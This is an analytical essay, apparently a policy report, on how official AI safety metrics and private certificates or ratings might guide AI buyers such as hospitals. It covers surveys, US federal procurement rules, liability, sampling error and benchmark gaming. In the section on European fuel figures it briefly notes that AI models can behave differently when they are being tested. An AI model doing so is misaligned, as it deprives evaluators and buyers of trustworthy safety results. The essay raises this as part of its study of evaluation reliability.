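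A simple rating doesn't always have a large effect. Federal star ratings for home health agencies raised the share of patients choosing a high-quality agency by only 0.88 percentage points, according to a study described on the blog Healthcare Economist. Patients often choose these agencies on a doctor's or hospital's recommendation and may never see the stars.

A government could publish a simple grade for each AI system alongside the detailed test results. A large buyer with its own technical staff could use the details, while a small hospital would probably depend on the grade.

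## How AI buyers treat official evaluations and private certificates

Unlike car buyers, AI buyers cannot yet compare an official grade with a private one. But researchers have asked ordinary people whose AI certificates they would trust, and the US government has written rules for its own AI purchases. In a few cases, a government and private raters have also treated the same developer very differently.

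### Whose certificate people trust

In *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, Blösser and Weihrauch asked 404 people in the UK how much they would approve of one kind of body certifying AI. Each participant rated a single kind of certifier from 1 to 7 for eight uses of AI, such as reading medical scans and setting insurance prices. The researchers told everyone that the certifier would apply the same international standards, so the groups differed only in who did the checking.

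| Certifier | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Government | 4.79 |
| Non-governmental organisation | 4.47 |
| Commercial third party | 4.19 |
| The company itself | 4.17 |

The government's lead over commercial certifiers is modest but unlikely to be due to chance. If approval followed a normal distribution, a randomly chosen person from the government group would give a higher score than one from the commercial group about 61% of the time. The government's lead over non-governmental organisations could easily be due to chance. So an official AI metric might have an advantage over a paid auditor but little or none over a non-profit like METR or the Future of Life Institute.

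People clearly preferred the government to commercial certifiers for health and safety uses of AI, but not for finance or for social uses such as allocating housing and pensions. Blösser and Weihrauch suggest that this is because government agencies do most health and safety regulation in the UK. Another possibility is that a government certifying AI for housing or pensions would often be checking its own system.

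The researchers chose the UK partly because trust in government is low there, so the government's lead might be larger elsewhere. However, they cite two earlier surveys in which governments were among the bodies people trusted least to develop AI. People may still want the government to inspect it.

Participants approved of commercial certifiers no more than of companies certifying themselves. They may have distrusted anyone who profits from a certificate, or not understood the difference between the two. A hospital's purchasing staff should know that an outside auditor at least provides a second review, so they might favor commercial auditors over self-certification more than these participants did.

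In *How to Certify AI*, Kahdan, Stead and Salge (2024) studied 203 Germans using conjoint experiments, in which people judge certificates that differ in several ways at once and the researchers work out how much each feature matters. The choice of certifying organisation had the largest effect on how trustworthy people thought the AI was. How often the certifier repeated its checks and what criteria it used had moderate effects, while self-certification had almost none.

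For high-risk uses, participants trusted certificates for the AI application more than certificates for the developer's general management of AI. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers management, so it may reassure patients less than a certificate for the record-summarising system would. For low-risk uses, management certificates worked best.

### How labels affect systems with and without them

In three experiments, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, tested whether a "trustworthy AI" label would make people more willing to use a system. In the first two, participants imagined applying for a job at a company that used AI to screen applicants. The third added university admissions, and music and television recommendations. A simple label stated only that the AI was trustworthy, while a detailed one also listed seven requirements, such as privacy and human oversight.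 This table shows how much each label raised people's answers on scales from 1 to 7:

| Experiment | Participants | Label | Trust in the system's competence | Intention to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | Simple | +0.95 | +1.10 |
| 2 | 232 | Simple | +2.06 | +2.21 |
| 2 | 232 | Detailed | +2.63 | +2.46 |
| 3 | 846 | Detailed | +0.79 | +0.64 |

The simple label had twice the effect in the second experiment as in the first, although the system and the label were the same. The gap is too large to be chance. The researchers recruited participants for both experiments through social media and personal messages, so they may have reached different kinds of people. The third experiment found the smallest effects, and it deserves the most weight because it was the largest and its participants roughly matched the UK population.

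The label's effect on intention in the third experiment (0.43 standard deviations) was close to the government's lead over commercial certifiers in the study by Blösser and Weihrauch (0.40). This suggests that who issues a certificate could matter about as much as whether there is one, although the two studies asked different questions.

The researchers told participants in the third experiment that a specialised foundation had awarded the label, using criteria from an expert group set up by the European Commission. Because a private body applied a standard written by an official group, we can't tell which of the two people trusted. AI certificates may often combine private checking with official standards, which would make the choice between official and private less clear-cut than it is for hospital ratings.

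The third experiment also tested how labelling one system affects opinions of an unlabelled one. Every participant judged two systems. One group saw a label on one of them, while the other group saw no labels. The researchers always stated when a system had not received a label.

| | Intention to use the first system | Intention to use the second system |
|---|---|---|
| Label on the first system only | 4.04 | 3.03 |
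| No labels | 3.40 | 3.32 |

The label added 0.93 points to the first system's lead over the second. About a third of this came from people thinking less of the system without a label. If the hospital sees a certificate only for System A, it may therefore mark System B down as well as marking A up, even if B's vendor is a small company that hasn't had time to apply.

Other experiments have found much weaker effects. In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through an automated financial adviser. One group learned that a reliable agency had certified the adviser's processes as unbiased. Another learned of a mathematical proof that the adviser would respect their investment preferences. A third received no such assurance, and a fourth had a certified human adviser. These differences had almost no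 effect on trust or on how much people invested.

A small sample probably doesn't explain this, because if the four groups were about equal in size, the study had a better than 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the British label experiment. Tausch and colleagues mention a theory that labels help only when trust starts below a certain level, and people may already trust an adviser their bank provides. The wording may also matter, since British participants read that the unlabelled system had no certificate, which could have sounded like a criticism.

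People hardly responded to the proof, although it should have been the most convincing assurance. A test covers only the cases that someone tries, while a proof covers every possible input, such as every cautious investor who might use the adviser. This suggests that people don't weigh evidence by its precision in the way the hospital's formula would require. They responded much more strongly to learning whether their investment had succeeded or failed. A hospital that tries both systems for a month might likewise rely more on the errors its own doctors notice than on either score.

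The participants in these four studies were all members of the public, and none saw two certificates that disagreed. Purchasing staff have more time, can ask for the full audit report and may have to justify their decision. The studies are better evidence of how patients would react to a certificate on the hospital's system than of which system the hospital would buy.

### Official testing that helps agencies choose

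The US government is a large AI buyer with its own testing body, CAISI. In March 2026, CAISI agreed to help the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for federal agencies. Under the plan described in NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), CAISI would develop ways to test the performance and security of AI tools in real work on USAi, GSA's shared AI platform, and the two would write guidelines for other agencies.

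GSA also promised checklists and help choosing and interpreting benchmarks. Neither announcement sets a pass mark or excludes any product. The stated aim is to help agencies adopt AI faster and with more confidence, which gives GSA some reason to avoid a test that many products would fail.

According to *AI strategies and compliance plan* (Whitman, 2025), an agency can use the platform to run the same tests on several commercial models, compare their answers side by side and export the results for its own reviewers or outside auditors. *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026) reported in June that more than 25 agencies were using it.

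CAISI's help with testing methods could make agencies rely less on official scores. Suppose an agency uses those methods to test Systems A and B on its own documents and gets 50 for A and 80 for B, with half the standard error of the official test. Combining these results with the official scores of 80 for A and 50 for B gives estimates of 56 for A and 74 for B, so the agency should buy B. CAISI's methods would have influenced the purchase even though B has the lower official score.

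GSA staff who want to use AI in a way that the agency considers "high-impact", such as matching faces to verify people's identities, must first submit an impact statement, a plan for independent evaluation and results from real-world tests. GSA then monitors the system and requires staff to register it again every year. Approval depends on how the agency will use the AI, so the same model could be approved for one purpose and rejected for another.

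Agencies need skilled people to do all this, and many don't have enough. *Six Ways Federal Agencies Keep Getting AI Procurement Wrong* summarises an April 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. Officials at all five departments and agencies in the report said access to experts was a problem. An agency without a data scientist may rely on a simple grade or the vendor's word, even if CAISI has written an excellent testing guide.

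### Results that other buyers cannot see

An official evaluation can influence outside buyers only if they know the result. In June, Hsiao's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026) reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described a tiny division with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House completed its voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but kept it private.

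There are good reasons to withhold some results, since a detailed account of how a model helps people build weapons could be dangerous. But secrecy could lead public and private buyers to opposite choices. Suppose A scored 80 on the official test and B scored 50, but only federal agencies could see those scores. The agencies might buy A, while a hospital that saw only the auditor's ratings, 50 for A and 80 for B, would buy B.

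The government has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and some of its work is still public. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses, which the centre developed with Scale AI. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which were typically about 50% accurate, while the best reached about 67%. The models usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous.

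DualChem is partly official and partly private. The government chose the subject and supplied expertise on the risks, while Scale built the test and ran it on the models. Scale keeps the questions secret so that developers cannot train their models on them, which should make the results more reliable but harder for outsiders to check. Scale sells testing to both companies and governments, so buyers would want to know whether any developers it tests are also its clients.

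In November the centre also asked for comments on draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is how much more a person can do with AI than without it. The guidance and the chemistry benchmark are useful to a government worried about weapons, but the hospital would learn almost nothing from them about invented drug doses.

Buyers might also doubt the centre's independence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) covered an October report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A month later, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Closer links could give the centre more influence over agencies, but could also make a good result look like a political favour.

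Another part of the Commerce Department has a more obvious conflict of interest. Its National AI Center opened in March to help American AI companies sell abroad. Smith (2026), in *National AI Center to Connect AI Firms With Federal Buyers*, reports that the department now wants the center to help evaluate those companies' products for federal agencies, in partnership with GSA. The center has a reason to be lenient because its job is to increase the companies' sales.

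### What federal AI contracts require

GSA's new contract terms for AI took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes the main terms that bear on safety:

- The government can run its own automated tests of a language model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", along with anything else it chooses.
- It can suspend use of the model at any time. An earlier draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had fixed a performance problem.
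- The vendor must tell the government within seven days about any significant change that weakens safeguards, increases bias or makes answers less accurate.
- The vendor must make reasonable efforts to have the model answer factual questions accurately and admit when the evidence is uncertain.

These terms give the government power after the purchase, whereas a certificate mostly helps before it. Developers update their models often, so an auditor's score of 80 from March may no longer be right in June. With the seven-day notice, an agency would know when to test again. A hospital could ask for the same notice in its own contract, though a small hospital may lack the bargaining power to get it.

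The testing power covers more than safety. A 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles". GSA removed most references to those principles from its final terms, but vendors must still provide related documents and testing methods on request. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but worries that officials could use "ideological content" as an excuse to reject a vendor.

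Suppose an agency suspended System A without giving a reason. The hospital might assume A had failed a safety test, when officials had actually objected to its answers about politics. An official decision can therefore mislead other buyers even if every official measurement is accurate. Agencies can avoid this by publishing the safety result separately from the purchasing decision.

The rules also cover where AI comes from. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft from earlier in the year, defined American AI systems as those that companies develop and produce in the United States. The final terms still include requirements about foreign control. Vendors need not pass these requirements on to suppliers of models whose code, data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are all public, but the exception does not cover models with only public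 weights. A foreign model could face restrictions under these rules even if it did better on every safety test.

### Three cases that look like conflicts

People continued to use the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models after CAISI published a critical assessment of them in September 2025. But DeepSeek also did badly on the private safety benchmarks in the AI Safety Index. The official and private results mostly agreed, so this case doesn't clearly show which buyers would follow if the two disagreed. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models for free, and many users may have cared more about that than about either assessment.

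Even a fall in DeepSeek's use would have been hard to interpret. Some organisations avoid Chinese AI because of where their data might go or who could influence the developer, and they would have done so whatever CAISI found. Others may have discounted CAISI's findings because its mission includes American competitiveness.

The second case concerns xAI, which has poor grades in the AI Safety Index. In September 2025 GSA agreed to offer xAI's models to federal agencies for 42 cents per agency. The month before, it had agreed to offer models from Anthropic, which does best in the Index, for $1. GSA clearly didn't require good private safety grades for these deals. But the government had published no good safety score for xAI that could have outweighed the bad private one, so official and private ratings didn't conflict in this case either. Low prices and a wish to give agencies several options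 seem a more likely explanation for the deals.

Being on a purchasing list also doesn't mean that agencies choose the product. Better evidence would be which models they use when several are available at almost no cost. According to Whitman, GSA's platform records how much agencies use AI models. If GSA released the figures, researchers could check whether agencies used a model less after a bad private grade or a bad official test result. They would need to allow for differences in performance, since agencies may prefer a model because it writes better summaries.

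In the third case, the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies in early 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, although private raters ranked the company first for safety. Burr's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* traces the order to Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which insisted that the company allow its model to be used for "all lawful purposes".

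The order shows that a government can exclude a supplier whatever its private ratings, but not that an official safety metric outweighs those ratings, because the dispute was about how the military could use the model, rather than its test results. Agencies also had to comply, so we can't tell from their compliance which source they believed. A developer's refusal to allow certain military uses might even count in its favour with some private raters, while a defence ministry would see it as a reason not to buy.

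A test would need a published official safety score, a private rating that disagreed with it, and buyers free to follow either. None of the three cases had all of these. The cases do suggest that price, access and politics can decide large purchases before anyone compares safety scores, much as the sceptic would expect.

### Private companies and their auditors

Private companies don't have to follow federal purchasing rules, and there is less evidence on how they choose. Many firms offer to help them. The *AI Governance Vendor Report 2026* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, sorts the services into four groups: policy and compliance, technical evaluation, auditing, and consulting.

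Many firms offer more than one of these services. A firm that advises a developer on its safety procedures and later audits them would be judging its own advice. The EU's rules for sustainability raters restrict such combinations, and a hospital could check for this conflict by asking vendors whether their auditor had also consulted for them.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors they choose. This fairly describes most certificates that a vendor would show a hospital, but not the AI Safety Index, which grades companies without their permission. The proposed clearinghouse would accredit evaluators and help fund them, so buyers could trust a private rating more without the government having to define a metric.

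For now, a buyer may find a management certificate such as ISO/IEC 42001 most useful for screening vendors. A purchasing officer can check for one in a few minutes without understanding AI. But if eight of ten bidders held one, the buyer could exclude only two and would still know very little about the safety of the other eight products.

The same is true of official testing that only catches very bad models. The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models for the government. According to the British business publication Raconteur, the institute might help buyers avoid the worst models, but it doesn't examine how a model will behave in a particular organisation. Raconteur compares it to a body that sets safety standards for power tools, which may be excellent but won't protect someone who drills into a live cable.

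### Who pays when the system fails

Raconteur also warns that organisations remain liable for what goes wrong when they deploy AI, even if the government has tested the model. Liability gives buyers a financial reason to care about safety, but it doesn't by itself make them prefer an official measure to a private one.

Suppose the hospital has tried both systems and expects A to cause three successful claims a year and B two, at $200,000 each. B also costs $100,000 a year more than A. The hospital's choice then depends on who pays the claims:

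| Liability rule | Hospital's yearly cost of claims with A | Hospital's yearly cost of claims with B, plus its higher price | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor pays 90% of claims | $60,000 | $140,000 | A |
| The hospital pays all claims | $600,000 | $500,000 | B |
| The hospital pays all claims, but only half if the system scored at least 60 on the official test | $300,000 | $500,000 | A |

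In the first row, the hospital has little reason to pay for a safer system because the vendor bears most of the cost. If the hospital bears the cost instead, it buys B, the safer system. In the last row, the law rewards hospitals for following the official score. Only A's score is high enough, so the hospital goes back to A even though it knows B would harm fewer patients.

Lawmakers might like a rule that reduced buyers' liability for following the official metric, because it would give buyers certainty. It would work well if the official test were the best available guide. But it would lead buyers to follow the metric even when they had better information, much as regulations gave investors a reason to use credit ratings whether or not they found them informative. A rule that reduced liability for any reasonable safety check, including a good private audit, would distort the choice less,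 but courts would have to decide which audits were good enough.

Insurers could also change how much weight buyers give to official scores and private certificates. They might refuse to cover a system without a particular certificate, or charge less for one with a good official score. An insurer could learn from experience which of the two predicts claims, but a single hospital would see too few claims to tell. If system A causes an average of three claims a year at each hospital and system B causes two, and claims occur independently, A would still cause no more claims than B in about 41% of years at any one hospital. Across 100 hospitals using each system, A's total would almost always be higher.

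If the insurer found that the auditor's ratings predicted claims and the official scores didn't, it could base its premiums on the auditor's ratings. The hospital would then have a reason to follow the auditor without having to judge the two methods itself. This would work only for harms common enough to produce claims, such as wrong drug doses.

### Disclosure rules for AI in health records

US hospitals already have some experience with compulsory disclosure about AI. Since January 2025, federal rules have required companies that sell certified health record software to give users information about any predictive AI they supply with it. The rules list 31 items, including the AI's purpose, its training data, and how the developer tested its accuracy and fairness.

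This is much closer to what the hospital needs than a report on a developer's plans for catastrophic risks, because it concerns a particular product. But each developer still chooses its own tests instead of reporting a mandated metric. The vendor of System A could report its accuracy for healthy young adults while the vendor of System B reported results for elderly patients with several diseases, and B might look worse only because its test was harder.

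The disclosures could also improve private ratings. An auditor who knew how each vendor had tested its AI could spot the easy test and adjust for it, or repeat both tests on the same patients.

In December 2025 the health department proposed removing these disclosure requirements as part of a wider cut in health software rules. Without them, a hospital would depend more on what vendors chose to disclose and on outside auditors, who would also have less information. A large hospital group could protect itself by requiring the same 31 items in its contracts. A small hospital would find that harder, and is also less likely to have staff who can tell an easy test from a hard one.

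## Where the comparison between green revenue and an AI safety metric fails

Most of the differences between an AI safety score and green revenue would make the score a weaker guide. Some would weaken private ratings just as much, so not all of them favour the auditor.

### A count from the accounts and a sample of behaviour

A company can examine all of its revenue for a year and add up the part that qualifies as green, though people may dispute the classification. An AI system can receive an endless variety of prompts, so testers try some of them and estimate how it would respond to the rest.

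Suppose testers give System A 1,000 prompts and it invents a drug dose in 10 answers. The measured failure rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. If System B fails 18 times in 1,000, its measured rate is almost twice as high, but two equally safe systems would differ by at least that much about 13% of the time. If the true rates were 1% and 1.8%, testers would need about 3,400 prompts per system for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

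Rare failures are even harder to measure. A system with no failures in 1,000 test prompts could still have a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. At a hospital that produces 100,000 summaries a year, that could mean as many as 300 summaries with invented doses.

These figures assume the prompts are independent, but tests often include groups of related questions, such as ten about the same patient. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) shows that accounting for such groups can more than triple the standard error. If it tripled here, the 1,000 prompts would be only as informative as 111 independent ones, and the interval for System A would be about 0.2% to 5%.

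A larger sample also can't make up for kinds of prompts that nobody tested. The US standards agency NIST published guidance in February 2026 on what "accuracy" can mean. According to ExecutiveGov, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is an estimate for a wider population of similar questions. Even generalized accuracy covers only similar questions, so if all the prompts concerned adults' records in English, the interval gives the hospital no information about children's records in Spanish.

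Accountants also have long-established rules for measuring revenue, whereas NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices for testing AI as "only beginning to emerge".

Sampling error makes a safety score less precise than green revenue, but it affects the auditor's score as well as the government's. If the government used 1,000 prompts and the auditor used 250 of the same kind, the hospital's formula would give the official result four times the weight. The auditor has the advantage when it tests the kind of records the hospital uses and the government doesn't.

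### No natural score for an untested system

Revenue counts as green only once the company shows that it is. A company that does no paperwork therefore reports zero green revenue, and investors can treat an honestly calculated figure as a minimum. An untested AI system has no comparable default score. Zero would imply that it fails every question, which few systems do. An average score would reward vendors for avoiding the test.

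A law could still set a default for untested systems. If it treated them as failing, vendors would have a strong reason to take the test, and buyers would give the official result more weight. But the rule would treat a missing result as a bad one, and small vendors would suffer most if testing was expensive.

The law would also have to define when a system becomes untested again. Companies calculate green revenue once a year, but a vendor may update its AI every few weeks. If System A's score of 80 expired with each update, the hospital would often find no valid score, but if the score carried over, it could be out of date.

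A safety score also has no natural scale. Green revenue of 40% is twice as much as 20%, and a fund that invests equally in two such companies can report an average of 30%. A score of 80 depends on how hard the questions are, and a government could raise every vendor's score by adding easy ones. A hospital also can't judge two AI systems that work together by averaging their scores. If one writes summaries and the other checks them, the checker may catch nearly all the mistakes or make the same ones.

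Without a legal default, these problems make an official score less useful than green revenue. Private safety ratings have no natural scale either, but a good auditor can explain what a score of 80 means for a hospital.

### One model, many products

Accountants measure green revenue for the same company that an investor buys shares in, but an AI safety metric may not cover the whole product that a hospital buys. Testers may have examined only the model, without the instructions, tools and safeguards that the vendor supplies with it.

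*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how much the software around a model can change its safety score. The study tested six leading models on four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered the questions directly and then through three kinds of software, which gave 60,112 scored answers.

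Two of the three, one that prompts the model to reason in steps and one that uses several AI agents, lowered the average safety score by less than a point. The third, map-reduce, splits a task into parts, gives them to separate copies of the model and combines their answers. It lowered the average by 7.3 points, or about one more failure for every 14 questions.

Some individual models' scores changed much more than the averages. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Changes of that size could reverse the hospital's choice. If A fell from 80 by 16.8 points and B rose from 50 by 18.8, B would lead by 69 to 63. A product for summarising long patient records might well use map-reduce, with one copy of the model reading the medication list and another reading the allergy notes.

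Part of the effect probably came from the test rather than the models' behaviour. Many of the questions were multiple choice, and map-reduce usually removed the answer options before the separate copies saw the question. In a smaller experiment, Gringras asked the same questions with and without options. Removing the options raised the safety score by 4.8 points for bias and 19.6 for sycophancy, though the two formats also needed different scoring methods.

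A government designing an official metric would have to choose the question format, the scoring method and the software, and each choice could change which model ranked first. The choice of benchmark mattered even more, explaining 15.1% of the variation in results, compared with 0.5% for the software.

Gringras also estimated how reliably a single combined score would reflect real differences between models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate was 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88, so the score could be anywhere from useless to very reliable. Gringras concludes that no single score should decide whether an organisation deploys a model. One weakness of the study is that Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested, but the average effect of map-reduce remained when the analysis left that model out.

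Question-based tests may be an even poorer guide to AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents may adapt their behaviour during long interactions, which single answers can't predict. Field reports increasingly describe a gap between agents' performance on benchmarks and in use. Researchers at Princeton University measured the reliability of 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs and say their preliminary findings are consistent with those reports.

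A government could test finished products instead, but there are many of them. If vendors combine a model with five sets of tools, four sets of instructions and three sets of safeguards, there are 60 possible versions, and testing each with 1,000 prompts would take 60,000 prompts. A private auditor needs to test only the version that its client sells or buys. The official score therefore deserves less weight when it conflicts with an audit of the finished product, but not when it conflicts with a company scorecard or a management certificate, which usually concern the product even less directly.

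### How quickly a fixed test can wear out

ARC-AGI-3 is a test of reasoning in which an AI must work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve every game, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The best AI models then improved from almost nothing to a perfect score within eight months. Apart from the March figure, the scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*:

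| Date in 2026 | Best score so far |
|---|---|
| March | Under 1% |
| 9 July | 7.8% |
| 24 July | 30.2% |
| 2 September | 99.95% |
| 17 November | 100% |

Although the test measures capability rather than safety, it shows how soon a fixed test can stop separating the best models. By mid-November, six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had scored within 4 points of each other. The test still separated them from small models such as Claude Haiku 5.5, which scored under 3%.

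Changing a test's conditions can make it hard again after models have come close to a perfect score. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 99.9% with software that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. Its best score was 62.7% with the standard software, which kept only the notes it chose to write.

Someone then has to decide which test conditions are fair. In August, OpenAI disputed an earlier result for GPT-5.6 Sol and published a better one with different settings. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, responded that developers could use general settings available to all customers but not software made for the test, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported. A mandated metric would need similar rules, and developers would have a commercial reason to contest them.

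Once official scores are close together, private ratings can decide the purchase even if they deserve much less weight. Suppose A and B score 98 and 97 on the official test, and the auditor still gives them 50 and 80. With four fifths of the weight on the official score, the hospital estimates A at 88.4 and B at 93.6. It would choose B, because A's one-point lead on the official test is too small to offset B's 30-point lead with the auditor.

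Green revenue doesn't have this problem. If every company reached 100%, investors could no longer use the metric to choose between them, but all of the revenue would still meet the criteria. A safety test on which every model scored 100% might just have become too easy.

Safety tests may also last longer than ARC-AGI-3 did. In Gringras's study, models answering directly gave non-sycophantic answers only 33.8% of the time, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. A government could replace the questions regularly, but if A scored 80 on the spring questions and B scored 75 on harder autumn ones, the hospital couldn't compare them until someone tested A on the autumn questions.

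A private benchmark with fixed questions has the same problem, so the difference favours private raters only if they replace their tests sooner than the government does.

### What happened to Europe's official fuel figures

Once a measure matters to sellers, they have a reason to improve the result without improving the product. Official figures for cars in Europe show how large the gap between test results and actual performance can become. Carmakers test new models in a laboratory, and the EU uses the results to set limits on carbon dioxide emissions. For a given fuel, emissions are proportional to the amount burned, so a car that emits 20% more than its official figure also uses 20% more fuel than that figure implies.

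Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values*, compared the official figures with emissions on the road:

| Type of car | Year of registration | Laboratory test | Emissions on the road above the official figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol and diesel, including ordinary hybrids | 2001 | Old | 4% |
| Petrol and diesel, including ordinary hybrids | 2016 | Old | About 37% |
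| Petrol and diesel, including ordinary hybrids | 2021 | New | 18% |
| Petrol and diesel, including ordinary hybrids | 2023 | New | 19% |
| Plug-in hybrids | 2021 | New | 265% |
| Plug-in hybrids | 2023 | New | 401% |

The 2021 and 2023 figures come from meters inside about 8 million cars. The earlier figures come from other data, including drivers' reports, so the two periods aren't strictly comparable. Based on drivers' reports, the gap under the new test was only 11% to 12% from 2021 to 2023, although it was growing.

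Cheating isn't the only cause of the gap. For plug-in hybrids, the main cause is that the test overestimates how much people drive on electricity. Whatever the cause, the official figures exaggerated progress. Official emissions fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, while estimated emissions on the road fell by 15%. Among cars that still burned fuel, the official decline was 16% and the estimated decline on the road was 1%.

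Buyers could still rank cars correctly if every car exceeded its official emissions figure by the same percentage, but uneven errors distort comparisons. Plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 averaged 28 grams per kilometre officially and 138 on the road, according to The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating*. A petrol car with an official figure of 120 and a typical 19% gap would emit 143. A buyer who trusted the official figures would expect the petrol car to emit more than four times as much as the hybrid, but it would actually emit about 4% more.

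The same could happen if one AI developer trained its model on questions like those in the official test and another didn't. Green revenue is less exposed to this problem because a company has to earn revenue that meets published criteria, whereas a developer may be able to raise a test score with a little extra training. AI models can also behave differently when they are being tested.

The EU has responded by checking the laboratory results against real driving. The European Environment Agency says that new cars have had to carry fuel meters since 2021 so that regulators can tell whether the official figures remain representative. A health ministry could similarly collect the errors that hospitals find in AI summaries. Governments can also test AI models on data their developers haven't seen. NIST has started a programme to do this, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation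 Program to Benchmark Performance*.

Finding an error doesn't guarantee that anyone will correct it. The EU planned adjustments in 2025 and 2027 to its assumption about how much plug-in hybrids run on electricity, according to T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*. T&E, which campaigns for cleaner transport, calculated that plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 emitted 145 grams of CO2 per kilometre, compared with an official figure of 24. The Next Web reports that carmakers want the EU to cancel the 2027 adjustment.

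Private organisations were important in exposing the problem. The International Council on Clean Transportation, the non-profit that employs Díaz and colleagues, began publishing estimates of the gap in 2012, long before the meters existed. AI auditors could check official safety scores in the same way.

Buyers should give an official score less weight when sellers game it, but they will do so only if they learn about the gaming. Gaming also affects any well-known private benchmark. Tests are harder to game when an auditor writes new questions for each client, and sellers have less reason to try when few buyers use the results.

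### Harm to people who aren't buying

Many AI harms fall on people other than the buyer. A hospital suffers if its AI system wastes doctors' time, but patients are harmed if the system invents a dose, and strangers are harmed if someone uses the same model to commit fraud.

Pollution also harms outsiders, so green revenue is partly similar in this respect. But many investors look at green revenue because they care about those outsiders. Nipper and colleagues describe two reasons for investors to reward sustainable companies: such companies may face fewer lawsuits, lower compliance costs and less risk of boycotts, and some investors will pay extra for good behaviour even if it earns them nothing. By contrast, a hospital looking for software is probably not trying to prevent fraud against strangers.

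Suppose System A's failures cost the hospital $100,000 a year and cost nobody else anything. System B's failures cost the hospital $50,000 a year and outsiders $500,000. A government that counted all the harm would give A the better score. A private auditor working for hospitals might count only the hospitals' losses and recommend B. If the systems are otherwise equal, a hospital that considers only its own costs should follow the auditor, unless the law makes it pay for the harm to outsiders.

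An official metric may lose influence over buyers because it counts harms that fall on other people. Those harms are also one of the best reasons for a government to set a standard, since private raters have little reason to measure them if their clients don't care about outsiders. A mandatory minimum score would address this better than a published score that buyers can ignore.

### China's standard for generative AI

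China has perhaps the nearest thing to an official safety metric in force today. GB/T 45654-2025 is a national standard for services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. It took effect in November 2025 and appears in English translation as the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). These are its main tests of what a service produces:

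| What testers measure | Minimum sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Answers free of 31 listed risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% |
| Refusal of questions the service should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% |
| Refusal of questions the service should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% |

Testers run the first check twice, once by hand and once with software. They draw the questions from a bank of at least 2,000, which needs updating at least once a month. This should keep the test useful for longer than a fixed one.

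Passing depends partly on luck. In a single check of 1,000 questions, a service whose true rate of acceptable answers was 89% would pass about 17% of the time, while one at 91% would fail about 12% of the time. Requiring two passes makes a bad service less likely to pass, but also makes a good one more likely to fail.

A service could also meet the 90% threshold while failing on the hospital's main worry. Most of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination, business misconduct and other people's rights. One of the 31 is seriously inaccurate content in services such as medical information, and the bank must include only 20 questions on it. If a bank of 2,000 questions had just 20 on this risk, a service could get all 20 wrong and lose about one percentage point, when it could lose 10 and still pass.

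The standard is officially voluntary. Tech Jacks Solutions' *TC260 National AI Standards* lists it as recommended, unlike China's mandatory standard for labelling AI-generated content. But according to its introduction, the standard supports the filing and registration of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Providers of those services may therefore have less choice in practice than "recommended" suggests.

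Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the translation, doubts whether officials can enforce the standard's stricter parts when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and change their models so fast. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, so some of the companies it covers had a say in choosing the test.

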